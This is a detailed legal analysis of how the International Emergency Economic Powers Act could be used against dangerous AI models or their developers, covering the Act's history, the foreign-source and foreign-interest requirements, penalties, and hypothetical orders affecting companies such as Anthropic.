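# The International Emergency Economic Powers Act as a Tool Against Dangerous AI Activity

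## What is IEEPA and how does a president use it?

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is a 1977 United States law. It lets a president who has declared a national emergency control economic dealings in which foreigners have a stake. A president can use it to freeze a foreign company's American bank account, forbid Americans to trade with that company, or allow the trade under a licence with conditions. Most American economic sanctions are based on it. Presidents first used it against foreign governments, later against terrorists, drug traffickers and hackers, and since 2019 also against foreign technology.

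Congress did not write the act with artificial intelligence in mind. Whether it could stop a dangerous AI model, or the company behind one, depends largely on the wording of section 1701, which covers when the president may act, and section 1702, which covers what the president may then do. Congress wrote much of that wording in reaction to an older law.

### The 1917 law and the 1977 repair

Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in October 1917, six months after the United States entered the First World War. In their Congressional Research Service history, *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024) count it among 22 wartime statutes that gave President Wilson control over private business. Section 5(b) of the act covered foreign exchange, gold exports and transfers of credit abroad, but not purely domestic credit.

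That limit lasted until March 1933, when President Roosevelt cited section 5(b) to close every bank in the country for four days, although the United States was at peace and most of the transactions were domestic. Congress ratified the closure three days later by extending the section to any national emergency the president declared. The House debated the bill for 38 minutes, and members had no copies, only a draft the Speaker read aloud. In 1941 Congress added a power to seize property permanently, and by then the section covered any property in which a foreign country or foreign national had an interest.

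Emergencies also stayed in force after their causes had passed. President Truman declared one in 1950 over Korea, and in 1968 President Johnson relied on it to restrict American companies' investments abroad, out of concern for the balance of payments. A Senate committee under Frank Church and Charles Mathias reported in the 1970s that the country had technically been in a state of emergency since 9 March 1933, with four declarations in force at once.

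Congress responded with two laws. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 set rules for declaring, renewing and ending emergencies. The next year, the House Committee on International Relations (1977) proposed separating the president's wartime economic powers from the peacetime ones. It described the old section of the Trading with the Enemy Act as "essentially an unlimited grant of authority". The resulting law confined that act to wartime and created IEEPA for peacetime emergencies. IEEPA kept the old wording about property in which a foreigner has an interest. It dropped the power to take title to property and covered bank transfers only if a foreigner had an interest in them, so a president could not use it to repeat Roosevelt's bank holiday.

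The committee thought of emergencies as "rare and brief", but the reform failed to keep them so. The first IEEPA emergency, which President Carter declared in November 1979 over the hostages in Tehran, is still in force. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026) extended it on 3 November 2026 for another year. In their September 2025 update, Casey and colleagues counted 77 emergencies invoking IEEPA, 46 of them ongoing, and found that such emergencies often last nearly a decade. Their count is the latest official one, but the total has since changed. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026), which runs to June 2026, adds two from January, on Venezuelan oil revenue and on Cuba. President Trump declared another in August, over the electricity grid, and has ended the ones on Ethiopia and Hong Kong.

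None of the 91 titles on the Brennan Center's list mentions artificial intelligence. The most closely related emergencies concern malicious hacking (2015), the technology supply chain (2019), American investment in sensitive foreign technology (2023) and foreign access to Americans' bulk data (2024).

### From a threat to a binding order

The president must first find that a threat meets the test in section 1701(a) of the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter. The threat must be "unusual and extraordinary", it must endanger the national security, foreign policy or economy of the United States, and its source must lie "in whole or substantial part" outside the country. Lawyers can dispute all of these terms, but the foreign-source requirement matters most for AI because many of the leading developers are American.

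Section 1701(b) lets a president use these powers only against the declared threat, so a new threat needs a new declaration. Congress added this limit because President Johnson had used the Korean emergency to deal with a different problem. Even so, presidents have avoided new declarations by describing a new measure as a further step against an old threat. Part of President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, for example, used the 2015 hacking emergency as the basis for rules that would make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

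The president then declares a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act, sends the declaration to Congress, and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The emergency lapses on the declaration's anniversary unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Economic Sanctions* (2026) explains. An emergency over foreign equipment in the electricity grid lapsed this way. President Trump declared it in a May 2020 order, President Biden suspended the order for 90 days the following January, and the Brennan Center found no record that anyone formally continued or ended the emergency.

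The president needs no approval from Congress or a judge before using IEEPA, but must keep Congress informed. Section 1703 tells the president to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance". The president must then immediately report the circumstances, the reasons for treating them as a foreign-sourced threat, the measures and the countries they affect, with updates at least every six months. Congress can end an emergency only by a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The 1976 act originally let the two houses end one without the president's signature, but the Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional. Nobody in Congress attempted to end an IEEPA emergency until 2023.

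The president usually declares the emergency in an executive order that also sets out the measures and assigns a department to carry them out. A recent example is the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), dated 26 August. It returned to a concern from 2020 that foreign-made grid equipment might contain hidden digital access. According to *White House Releases Executive Order Declaring a National Emergency* (Willrich, 2026), the order authorises the energy secretary to prohibit future transactions in such equipment and to impose conditions on equipment already in place.

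How quickly an order takes effect depends on how it is written. An order that names its targets and freezes their property can bind every American bank as soon as the president signs it. If the order only authorises a secretary to impose prohibitions, it binds nobody until the secretary acts. The supply-chain order of May 2019 was of the second kind, and the Commerce Department did not publish its main implementing rule until January 2021. A twenty-month delay would defeat the purpose of an order against a dangerous AI model already in use.

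Section 1704 lets the president issue regulations, including definitions, and presidents delegate that power, mostly to the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). The Treasury maintains 45 sets of sanctions regulations and a consolidated list of people and companies whose property Americans must freeze. Adding a name to such a list is called a "designation". The system also has two kinds of licence. A general licence permits a type of dealing for everyone who meets its terms, and a specific licence permits one applicant to do one thing.

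### What section 1702 allows

The powers themselves sit in section 1702(a)(1), which the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* section prints with its later amendments. Clause (A) is about money. It lets the president investigate, regulate or prohibit:

- transactions in foreign exchange;
- transfers of credit or payments through banks, to the extent that a foreign country or national has an interest in them;
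- imports and exports of currency or securities.

An AI order would rely most on clause (B), which covers property, because it can reach software, server contracts, shares and customer accounts. The clause has nine verbs: investigate, block (during an investigation), regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent and prohibit. Congress added "block" in October 2001, after the September 11 attacks. The verbs apply to almost anything a person can do with property, including acquiring, holding, using, moving, importing and exporting it, but only if a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest" in that property. This foreign-interest requirement is separate from the foreign-source requirement, because a threat can come from abroad while the property the president wants to control is wholly American.

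Some of the statute's verbs allow a president to do much more than prohibit transactions. "Nullify" and "void" let a president undo a transaction that has already taken place. "Direct" and "compel" let a president order somebody to act, as President Carter did in January 1981 when he made American banks hand over frozen Iranian money under the deal that freed the hostages. Section 1702(a)(2) adds a power to demand records and sworn reports about the property and transactions involved. That power could be very useful to officials who do not yet know what a model can do or who is using it.

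Clause (C), also added in 2001, lets the president confiscate property, but only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked by a foreign country or foreign nationals. The property must belong to foreign parties that the president finds took part in the hostilities or attack. President Bush used this power in March 2003 to take Iraqi government funds that were already frozen in the United States. In other circumstances, the government can freeze property under IEEPA but cannot take ownership of it.

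Clauses (A) and (B) apply only if the person or the property involved is subject to American jurisdiction. An American bank, a cloud company in Virginia and a server in Oregon rented by a foreign firm all meet that test. A laboratory in Shenzhen that runs its own machines for customers in Brazil does not, although an order could still cut it off from American suppliers and banks.

### Blocking, bans and licences

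In practice drafters combine these powers into a few standard tools, and the choice between them makes a large difference to the target.

*Blocking* freezes property. Suppose OFAC designates a foreign AI company that keeps $2 million in a New York bank. The company still owns the money, but the bank must hold it, report it, and not pay it out to anyone, including the company. The company's other American contracts also stop, because Americans may no longer deal with it without a licence.

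A *transaction ban* is narrower. The energy secretary might use the grid order to forbid American utilities from buying control equipment made by a particular foreign manufacturer. The manufacturer could still collect its debts, use its American bank account and sell other products to Americans.

A *licensing condition* is a requirement the government attaches when it permits an otherwise prohibited transaction. For example, OFAC could let an American cloud provider keep serving the blocked AI company for thirty days if the provider accepts no new customers for the model and preserves the usage logs. An AI order would probably need licensing conditions as well as a prohibition, since hospitals or banks might already depend on the model and need time to replace it.

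### Penalties

Section 1705 makes it unlawful to violate an IEEPA order, regulation or licence, to attempt or conspire to do so, or to cause somebody else's violation. The civil penalty does not depend on intent. The statute caps it at $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and the government adjusts the fixed sum for inflation. The Office of Foreign Assets Control's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) raised that sum to $377,700. It did not rise for 2026 because a lapse in government funding had left officials without the October 2025 price data, according to *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, a memo from the White House budget office (OMB). The law firm Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* says agencies therefore continue to use the 2025 amounts.

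For a large company, the second half of the formula matters more. A cloud provider that knowingly or carelessly carried out a forbidden $10 million computing contract would face a civil penalty of up to $20 million. Wilful violations are crimes, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can issue a penalty notice, settle, or refer the matter to the Justice Department, under rules such as its *Penalties and Findings of Violation*. Section 1702(a)(3) protects people who comply in good faith from being sued for doing so.

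### Weights, hosted models and open-weight models

What an order can get hold of depends on where the AI model is and who has it.

*Model weights* are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how a trained model turns an input into an output. They are stored as ordinary computer files, so anyone with the files and enough computing power can run a copy of the model without the developer's help.

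A *hosted model* is one whose weights stay on the developer's or a cloud provider's servers. Users reach it over the internet through an app or a paid connection. The developer can refuse a customer or switch the model off. Running the service also requires accounts, payments and rented machines, and an order might forbid these dealings.

An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Once copies have spread, the developer cannot recall them, and a person who runs one on a private machine needs no further dealings with the developer. A developer can also offer the same model through its own service. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, released its R1 model in January 2025 both through its own app and as downloadable files.

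### The hurdles for an AI order

An emergency order against an AI model or its developer would have to get past the following:

- The threat must be unusual and extraordinary, with at least a substantial part of its source abroad.
- A foreign country or foreign national must have an interest in the property or transaction that the order controls.
- The order must respect the information exemption in section 1702(b), which keeps IEEPA away from personal communications and informational materials.
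- The measure must be one that the statute's verbs really authorise. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that they do not authorise tariffs, and under the major questions doctrine courts look for clear authorisation from Congress when a president claims vast economic or political power.
- There must be a person or some property under American jurisdiction for the order to act on.
- The order must satisfy the Constitution, in particular its guarantees of due process and free speech.

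## Must the danger come from abroad?

The danger must come from abroad at least in substantial part, though IEEPA does not define the "source" of a threat. It also does not require the foreigners responsible to be hostile or to have intended harm. A careless laboratory in Paris could therefore satisfy the requirement as easily as a military one in Beijing, while a careless laboratory in San Francisco might not, however dangerous its model.

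Two other tests apply alongside the foreign-source requirement: the threat must be "unusual and extraordinary", and the president may use the powers only to "deal with" it. How hard the tests are to meet depends mostly on who built the model and who is causing the harm. Four cases cover most of the possibilities:

- *A foreign hosted model.* A Chinese company runs a model for American users on its own servers in China. American officials find that it will guide almost anyone through an attack on a water utility.
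- *A foreign open-weight model.* A foreign laboratory publishes the weights of a model with the same ability. Americans download it, alter it and run it on their own machines.
- *An American model exploited from abroad.* Foreign hackers open accounts with an American developer and use its model to break into American networks, or they steal the weights and run a copy on servers overseas.
- *A wholly domestic failure.* An American company's model, running in an American data centre for an American customer, shuts down part of a hospital network. No foreigner played any role.

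### "Substantial part" or "primarily"?

IEEPA can cover a threat with sources both abroad and at home, as long as a substantial part of its source is foreign. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), in which the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, Chief Justice Roberts put the requirement more strictly, describing the threat as one "originating primarily" outside the United States. "Primarily" normally means more than half, while a substantial part can be less. Taken literally, his wording would make an order harder to defend whenever foreign and American causes mix, as they do once Americans have altered a foreign open-weight model.

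The phrase probably doesn't change the legal test, because it comes from the background part of the opinion and the case was about tariffs, not about where a threat begins. Others in the litigation paraphrased the clause just as loosely. In its brief to the justices, the U.S. government (2025) wrote of a threat "originating overseas", with no mention of parts. The dissenting judges in the Federal Circuit's *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump* (2025), an earlier stage of the same dispute, wrote "emanating in relevant part from abroad". A lower court would most likely apply the words Congress enacted. Still, six justices joined that part of the opinion, and a company fighting an AI order would certainly quote it. A careful drafter would therefore set out facts showing that the foreign contribution is the main one, if that is true.

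### How earlier orders found a foreign source

Presidents have usually met the foreign-source requirement by choosing which part of a problem to call the threat. President Obama's 2015 order on hacking, Executive Order 13694, covered attacks that start abroad as well as attacks directed by people abroad. The second category matters because foreign hackers often rent American servers, so the computers used in the attack are in the United States.

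In January 2021 President Trump relied on the same emergency to call for rules making American cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI called for the companies also to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with hacking. The data centre, the chips and the cloud company could all be American, because the foreign source of the threat was the customer and what the customer might do with the finished model. The Commerce Department proposed the rules in January 2024 but had not made them final when President Trump revoked Biden's order.

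Executive Order 13873, the 2019 order on the technology supply chain, identified the threat as Americans' use of equipment and services from suppliers under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction. The buyer could be American and the equipment could be installed in the United States. Executive Order 14117, the 2024 order on bulk data, similarly identified the threat as the continuing effort of certain countries to get information that American companies hold.

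An older emergency went further. When Congress let the main export control statute expire, presidents declared that foreigners' unrestricted access to American goods and technology was an unusual and extraordinary threat, and used IEEPA to keep the controls in force. Both the goods and the immediate cause of the problem were domestic.

Past practice carries some weight, though it is not a court ruling on what "source" means. When the Supreme Court decided what IEEPA's verbs cover, it looked at what presidents had done under the Act and counted the lack of any earlier tariff against the government. A president could cite decades of similar orders to support acting against foreign access to an American model, but would find nothing comparable in the technology orders to support acting against an accident inside an American data centre.

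### How closely judges look

In the tariff cases, the government argued that judges should not review these findings at all. It told the Supreme Court in its brief that a president is not an agency and need not give detailed reasons, and that Congress chose to monitor emergencies itself by requiring reports. It added that presidents often make the finding in a single sentence. In 1979, for example, President Carter declared that "the situation in Iran" was an unusual and extraordinary threat.

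Judge Taranto, writing for the four dissenters in the Federal Circuit, would have upheld the tariffs but did not fully accept that argument. He thought courts probably could not review the declaration of an emergency, because the National Emergencies Act sets no standard for what counts as one. But he thought they could review the finding of an unusual and extraordinary threat, because IEEPA does set a standard for that. A court could overturn the finding only after making every allowance for the president's predictions and judgements.

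He then showed that this review would stop few orders. The challengers had argued that trade deficits are decades old and so cannot be unusual. Taranto answered that the president's order relied on a rise of over 40 percent in the annual goods deficit in five years, and on particular harms to manufacturing and the defence industry. The challengers had not addressed those harms, so he rejected their argument. An AI order would face a similar objection if American models could already do what the foreign model does. The drafter's best protection would be to state what has changed and what damage the change could cause, since a challenger would then have to rebut those facts.

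Earlier courts were at least as deferential. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for the President to Impose Tariffs* (2025) cites the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which said judges owe "unique deference" to a president's finding of such a threat. It also cites a district court that heard a challenge to an emergency over foreign access to American goods and technology. The court said it "cannot question" the president's decision to call the threat unusual and extraordinary.

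The Supreme Court did not settle the matter. Three justices mentioned the government's claim that declarations are unreviewable, but only as a reason to doubt that Congress had given away the tariff power so casually. The economist Benn Steil, in *What is an “International Emergency,” and Who Gets to Decide?*, thinks this claim is the main danger, because if no court can ask whether an emergency exists, anything can be one. His example is the emergency declared over fentanyl from Canada, although the northern border accounted for less than 0.1 percent of American fentanyl seizures between 2022 and 2024.

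Judges might examine the foreign-source requirement more closely than the other requirements. They are reluctant to second-guess a president's prediction that a model is dangerous enough to be an "extraordinary" threat. But they decide for themselves what a statute's words mean, including whether a threat has its "source" abroad because some of its victims live there. Even the Federal Circuit dissenters said they were not relying on deference to the government's reading of the law. The tariff cases did not test the foreign-source requirement, however, because the challengers never denied that the threats had a foreign source.

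### What it means to "deal with" a threat

Judges have been more willing to review a president's response to an emergency than the emergency itself. In a 1975 ruling on President Nixon's import surcharge, an appeals court said that judges "will not hesitate to review the actions taken in response". According to the Congressional Research Service, the court required the measure to be reasonably related to the emergency. The surcharge met that test because it directly affected the balance of trade and, through that, the balance-of-payments deficit that Nixon wanted to reduce.

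The Court of International Trade, which hears customs disputes, applied a stricter version in May 2025. President Trump had put tariffs on goods from Canada, Mexico and China in response to drug trafficking and related crime. The court did not question that the drugs were a serious threat. It ruled that the tariffs failed to "deal with" them, because those words require "a direct link" between the measure and the problem. The tariffs fell on lawful goods unrelated to drugs and worked only by pressuring foreign governments.

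The Federal Circuit upheld the result for a different reason, and the Supreme Court then ruled out IEEPA tariffs altogether, so no higher court has adopted or rejected the trade court's reading. The four Federal Circuit dissenters did reject it, pointing out that the statute does not require a direct link and that the Supreme Court had approved President Carter's freeze of Iranian assets as a "bargaining chip" for the hostages' release. The government's brief also defended the tariffs as leverage, comparing them to taking away a teenager's car keys over undone chores.

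The Iranian example is hard to reconcile with a strict direct-link rule, because the frozen bank deposits had not caused the hostage-taking. The dissenters' looser test required that a measure aim at the declared threat and not be so broad that a judge could reliably infer another purpose.

Most measures against a dangerous model would satisfy either reading. If the model helps people attack water systems, an order forbidding American companies to host it acts on the problem directly. The two readings lead to different results when a president uses pressure instead. If the president had frozen the American assets of an unrelated Chinese carmaker until Beijing restrained an AI laboratory, the trade court would probably have struck down the freeze, but the dissenters might have allowed it.

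Even a properly targeted order could be challenged over the president's purpose. One early challenge to the tariffs on China relied on the president's statements as evidence that he had imposed them for reasons other than drugs. If a president banned a Chinese model as a security threat and then boasted that the ban would help American AI companies win customers, opponents would cite the boast as evidence that the ban had a commercial purpose.

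### The requirement in the four cases

A foreign-hosted model is an easy case because the developer, the weights, the servers and the people who decide what the model will refuse to do are all abroad. An American who uses a Chinese model to attack a water utility adds a domestic cause, but a substantial part of the threat's source is still in China. That would remain true if the company rented extra servers in Virginia, because it would still make its decisions in China.

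Whether the danger from the foreign open-weight model has a foreign source depends largely on how far the harm is from the original release. A foreign laboratory built and published the model, so on the day of release the source is plainly foreign. A year later, an American company may have retrained the model, removed its safeguards and put it on American servers, and an American customer may have done the damage. A president could still call the foreign release a substantial part of the source, but calling it the primary source would be much harder, so the chief justice's paraphrase could matter here.

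The drafter could borrow from the 2019 supply-chain order and define the threat as the use of models developed by companies under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction. That wording would cover a Chinese laboratory's models but not a French one's. The president would need a new declaration, or at least a different finding, to cover the French laboratory.

Foreign exploitation of an American model also meets the requirement of a foreign threat, provided that the order is about the exploitation. Foreign hackers who use an American model to break into American networks closely fit the 2015 hacking emergency. Thieves who copy the weights to servers overseas resemble the foreign governments in the bulk data order, which want something valuable that Americans hold. It is less clear how much the president could then do. Requiring the developer to check its foreign customers, or freezing the hackers'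 property, deals with foreign misuse. Shutting the model down for every American user would also stop the hackers, but a judge might well ask why closing the hackers' accounts was not enough.

The foreign-source requirement constrains the president most when the failure is wholly domestic. If the president wants the company to switch off the model that disabled the hospitals, White House lawyers will look for a foreign connection. They might find several: the same fault may have hit a hospital in Toronto, the company may run copies of the model on rented servers in Ireland, and its managers may say that they cut testing short because Chinese rivals were catching up.

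The best argument relies little on the accident itself. The president would find that hostile states are trying to steal or exploit American models, and that a model known to be able to disable a hospital is an especially valuable target. The threat would then be the foreign effort, as it was in the bulk data order, and the American fault would make it worse. The threat's source need only be foreign in "substantial part", so it can also have a domestic cause, and courts seldom contradict a president's prediction about what foreign governments will do.

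The best reply relies on the statute's word "source", which refers to where a threat comes from. A victim in Toronto shows only where some of the harm occurred. The Irish servers would count if copies running there were attacking American systems, but not if they were only answering customers' questions. Foreign competition may explain why the company hurried, but most American industries have foreign competitors, so if that were enough, the requirement would exclude almost nothing. The 1977 law also ruled out a repeat of Roosevelt's bank holiday, so a reading that restores a general domestic power is hard to defend.

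The "deal with" test limits even the argument about hostile states. A finding about foreign theft supports measures against theft, such as tighter security for the weights or limits on foreign accounts. It does not obviously support switching off a model because it malfunctions in American hospitals, since that is a different threat with no foreign source.

The reply seems clearly stronger unless copies of the model were attacking American networks from machines abroad. A substantial part of the threat's source would then arguably be foreign, whoever had built the model, and the case would look much more like that of the exploited American model.

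Even if the finding were weak, the company would have to obey the order or risk penalties while it sued, unless a judge quickly suspended the order. President Trump announced the drug-trafficking tariffs in February 2025. The trade court ruled against them that May, but importers kept paying until the Supreme Court decided the case in February 2026.

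## When does a foreigner have an interest in an American AI company?

Every large American AI company has foreign shareholders, customers or staff, but their interests seldom give the president power over the whole company. Section 1702 covers "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest", so the government must identify a foreign interest in the particular property it wants to control. An order against foreign hackers who exploit an American model could easily meet the foreign-source requirement but fail this one, because the model and the servers belong to Americans.

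Arguments about the phrase often run together claims of very different size:

- *An interest in a transaction.* A bank in Paris pays an American developer for a year's use of its model. The bank has an interest in that contract and in the money it paid in advance.
- *An interest in an asset.* A Canadian firm owns the building in Ohio where the developer keeps some of its servers. The firm has an interest in the building and in the rent.
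- *An interest in the whole company.* A foreign government secretly controls the developer through a Delaware company. It has an interest in everything the developer owns.

The government can stop the developer from serving the Paris bank by showing that the bank has an interest in its contract with the developer. But to freeze all of the developer's property, the government must show a foreign interest in all of that property, including the developer's contracts with American hospitals.

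### How OFAC defines "interest" and "property"

IEEPA defines neither "property" nor "interest", but section 1704 allows the president to issue definitions, and OFAC's are very broad. The eCFR's *Global Magnitsky Sanctions Regulations* (2024), which cover sanctions on human rights abusers and corrupt officials, define an interest in property as one "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect". OFAC's definition of property, reprinted in the Fifth Circuit's *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024), is a long list that includes money, ships, patents, and services and contracts "of any nature whatsoever". It ends with interests that are "present, future, or contingent".

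Under these definitions, a foreign investor who holds shares through a chain of funds has an indirect interest in those shares. A foreign customer who has ordered computing time for next year has a future interest. An engineer in London whose stock options depend on her staying until 2028 has a contingent interest.

One federal court applied the definition to a bidder's deposit. OKKO Business, which runs filling stations in Ukraine, sent €200,000 in 2012 to enter an auction held by a Belarusian company on OFAC's blocked list. OFAC refused to release the money, and the court upheld the refusal because it accepted that the Belarusian company had an interest in the deposit. The Export Law Blog complained that the ruling left unclear what limits, if any, remained on OFAC's authority.

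Judges may now give OFAC's definitions less weight. In *Holy Land Foundation for Relief and Development v. Ashcroft* (2003), a case about an American charity, the D.C. Circuit repeated an earlier ruling that the Treasury may choose its own definition of a property interest, subject only to deferential review. But in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. The same decision left some room for definitions that Congress has expressly asked the executive to write, as it arguably did in section 1704. The Fifth Circuit noted the question but did not need to answer it.

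### Two American charities

The leading cases on whether a foreigner can have an interest in everything an American organisation owns arose from asset freezes after the September 11 attacks.

The Seventh Circuit's *Global Relief Foundation, Inc. v. O'Neill* (2002) concerned an Illinois charity that worked in about 25 places abroad, including Afghanistan and Chechnya. In December 2001 the Treasury froze all the charity's assets while it investigated links to terrorism, and it designated the charity the following October. Global Relief argued that the freeze was unlawful whatever the evidence showed, because the charity was an American corporation that owned all its property and no foreigner could have an interest in that property.

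Judge Easterbrook agreed that the charity was American. Two of its three directors were foreign nationals, but he wrote that neither directors nor shareholders affect a company's citizenship. He rejected the rest of the argument because he read "interest" to include a beneficial interest, the right to benefit from property that someone else legally owns. He imagined Osama bin Laden putting his fortune into an Illinois trust, with a bank as trustee and instructions to buy weapons for al-Qaeda. The bank would legally own the money, but the danger would be the same as if al-Qaeda held it. He therefore concluded that judges should look at "how assets could be controlled and used". Global Relief operated abroad and spent its money for the benefit of foreigners, so the statute covered its property.

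The ruling left open whether the freeze was justified. Easterbrook wrote that a foreign beneficial interest does not automatically expose funds to a freeze, and he left the evidence about terrorism to the trial court. Judge Cudahy, who agreed with the result, warned that the concept of an interest could sometimes be "tenuous" and would need careful application.

Six months later the Holy Land Foundation, a Muslim charity in Texas, made a similar argument to the D.C. Circuit, saying that a foreigner's interest counts only if it is legally enforceable. The judges replied that the words "any interest" contain no such limit. They found ample evidence that the foundation raised money for Hamas, a Palestinian group already under sanctions, and that Hamas officials had given it funds. That was enough to show that Hamas had an interest in the foundation's property.

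Both rulings would help the government against an AI developer that a foreign intelligence service secretly ran through an American company, but much less against one with ordinary foreign investors. Easterbrook's remark that Global Relief's funds were "applied for the benefit of non-citizens" was about a charity whose main business was helping people abroad. Out of context, it could also describe any American company that pays dividends abroad, but those dividends are a small part of what a company does with its money.

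The government's briefs relied on stronger connections than that. In its brief opposing Supreme Court review in *Global Relief Foundation v. Snow*, the U.S. Department of Justice argued that foreigners had controlled the charity's assets as well as benefited from them. Foreign directors made up a majority of the board, so they had a legal right to decide where the money went.

The U.S. Department of Justice's brief in *Holy Land Foundation v. Ashcroft* also had to address a ruling that the government had lost. In 1992 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Iraq had no interest in a down payment that an American company had received for work for an Iraqi agency. According to the brief, the ruling meant only that when an American company has an ordinary commercial contract with a foreigner, the mere chance that some of the company's money will one day go to the foreigner does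 not give the foreigner an interest in that money. This concession would be very useful to an AI company whose only foreign links were its customers and suppliers.

### Why the 50 Percent Rule does not settle it

Companies that deal with sanctions every day often think of foreign ownership in terms of OFAC's 50 Percent Rule. The rule, set out in OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), automatically blocks a company if blocked persons together own at least half of it, directly or indirectly, even if OFAC has not listed the company itself. If one sanctioned businessman owns 30 percent of an AI company and another owns 25 percent, Americans must treat the company as blocked. If the second owns only 15 percent, the rule does not apply.

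The rule counts only owners who are already blocked. An unsanctioned Japanese company could own all of an American AI developer without triggering the rule. But the Japanese company would still be a foreign national with a very large interest in the developer, so a new order might well cover the developer's property.

A company can still be blocked if blocked persons own less than half of it. The OFAC guidance advises caution with companies in which blocked persons have a significant minority stake or exercise control by other means, because OFAC may designate those companies later. At fifty percent ownership, a freeze on an owner extends to the company without any further decision, but section 1702 also recognises smaller interests.

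Still, a company resisting an order could find some support in the rule. OFAC treats a blocked majority owner as having an interest in all of the company's property. It does not presume the same about a blocked owner with 5 percent, although it freezes that owner's shares. If a sanctioned person's small holding does not automatically create an interest in the company's servers, it is hard to see why an innocent foreigner's small holding should. The government would reply that the guidance describes how it enforces existing sanctions and was not meant to define the statute's limits.

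### What an order could reach at Anthropic

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has all the usual foreign links. None of them is a sign that the company acts for a foreign power. An order based on any of them would also have to deal with a declared foreign threat.

*Public shareholders.* Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, so an investor in Toronto or Tokyo can buy one through a broker. That investor has an interest in the share, and an order could stop them from selling it or receiving a dividend. Anthropic's servers, model weights and bank accounts belong to the company, but shareholders have a claim on whatever is left if it closes and pays its debts. An aggressive government lawyer could argue that this claim is a contingent interest in every asset.

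*Sovereign funds.* In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund, was one of the two lead investors, and MGX of Abu Dhabi and the Qatar Investment Authority also invested. The round's investors, American and foreign, together received just under 8 percent of the company. An order could freeze the foreign funds' shares, suspend their votes, undo a purchase or forbid Anthropic to accept more of their money.

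The funds' shareholdings would give the government a weak basis for controlling the weights. A trust whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic elects most of the company's directors, so a fund with a few percent of the shares cannot direct the company. The government's case would be much stronger if a fund had a side agreement entitling it to a copy of the weights, because the fund would then have an interest in the weights themselves. The position at OpenAI is similar, though one foreign holding is larger. The Japanese company SoftBank said at the end of 2025 that it owned about 11 percent.

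A foreign customer has an interest in its contract, its prepaid credit and perhaps a customised version of the model that Anthropic stores for it. An order could bar Anthropic from serving that customer, or every customer in a particular country, and could require records of how they used the model. Under the government's own reading of the 1992 case, an ordinary subscription should not give the customer an interest in the underlying weights, so the subscription would not justify cutting off Americans who use the same model.

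Even so, an order about foreign customers could do a lot of damage. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80 percent of Claude's consumer use came from outside the United States. A president could stop most of that use without claiming power over the whole company.

A foreign engineer at an American AI company has an interest in her salary, shares and employment contract. An order could freeze her pay or forbid the company to employ her. The definition of a foreign person in the eCFR rules could include an engineer with both French and American passports. An engineer's access to the model weights does not by itself give her an interest in them. If she were secretly keeping a copy for a foreign government, that government would have an interest in the copy, and an order could cover the drive it was on.

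A foreign company that owns a data centre or the machines inside it has an interest in that property. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would spend $50 billion on data centres in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, a cloud company founded in Britain. Section 1702 covers the "use" of property, so if a foreign company owned the machines in those data centres, an order could forbid Anthropic to use them even to serve Americans.

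Of a company's ordinary foreign ties, a foreign landlord probably gives the government the quickest way to interrupt a model. The interruption might not last, because the landlord has no interest in the weights and Anthropic could run them on Amazon's machines. To prevent that, the government would need to find a foreign interest in those machines or in the weights. Amazon has foreign shareholders too, so the government would be tempted to argue that any foreign shareholder is enough to create such an interest.

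### If one foreign shareholder is enough

The government could argue that a Canadian who owns one Anthropic share has an indirect interest in everything Anthropic owns. The words "any interest" can be read that way. But the same argument would also apply to Amazon, Ford and almost every other listed American company. Only businesses with no foreign owners would be clearly outside the president's power, and many of those have foreign lenders or customers.

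Congress is unlikely to have meant that a bank's foreign shareholders have an interest in every transfer the bank makes. The 1977 reform was supposed to rule out another bank holiday like Roosevelt's, and under that reading a president could again close the country's large banks.

The government has a serious argument that the law requires no minimum stake. Congress wrote "any interest" without setting a minimum, and a minimum would be easy to evade. If the law required a foreigner to own 25 percent, a hostile state could divide its holding among six front companies with 5 percent each, or own nothing and exercise control through a loan. Judge Easterbrook made much the same point about al-Qaeda setting up a company in Delaware.

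The government can also argue that other rules prevent abuse. A foreign interest only makes the property eligible for control. The president must still identify a foreign threat and choose a measure that deals with it, and a court can overturn a designation that lacks evidence. On this view, Ford's Canadian shareholders do not matter, because no president could connect Ford's assets to a foreign threat merely by pointing to those shareholders.

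The argument about evasion is convincing, but it only justifies looking behind the paperwork to see who really controls a company or benefits from it, which is a narrower rule than the government would need. The teacher in Toronto is not hiding anything and does not control the company. The other safeguards are weaker than they sound, because judges defer heavily to a president's finding of a threat. If they also treated a single foreign-owned share as a sufficient interest, very little of the 1977 limit on domestic power would remain. After the 2026 tariff ruling, judges are also more likely to ask for clear words from Congress before accepting so large a power.

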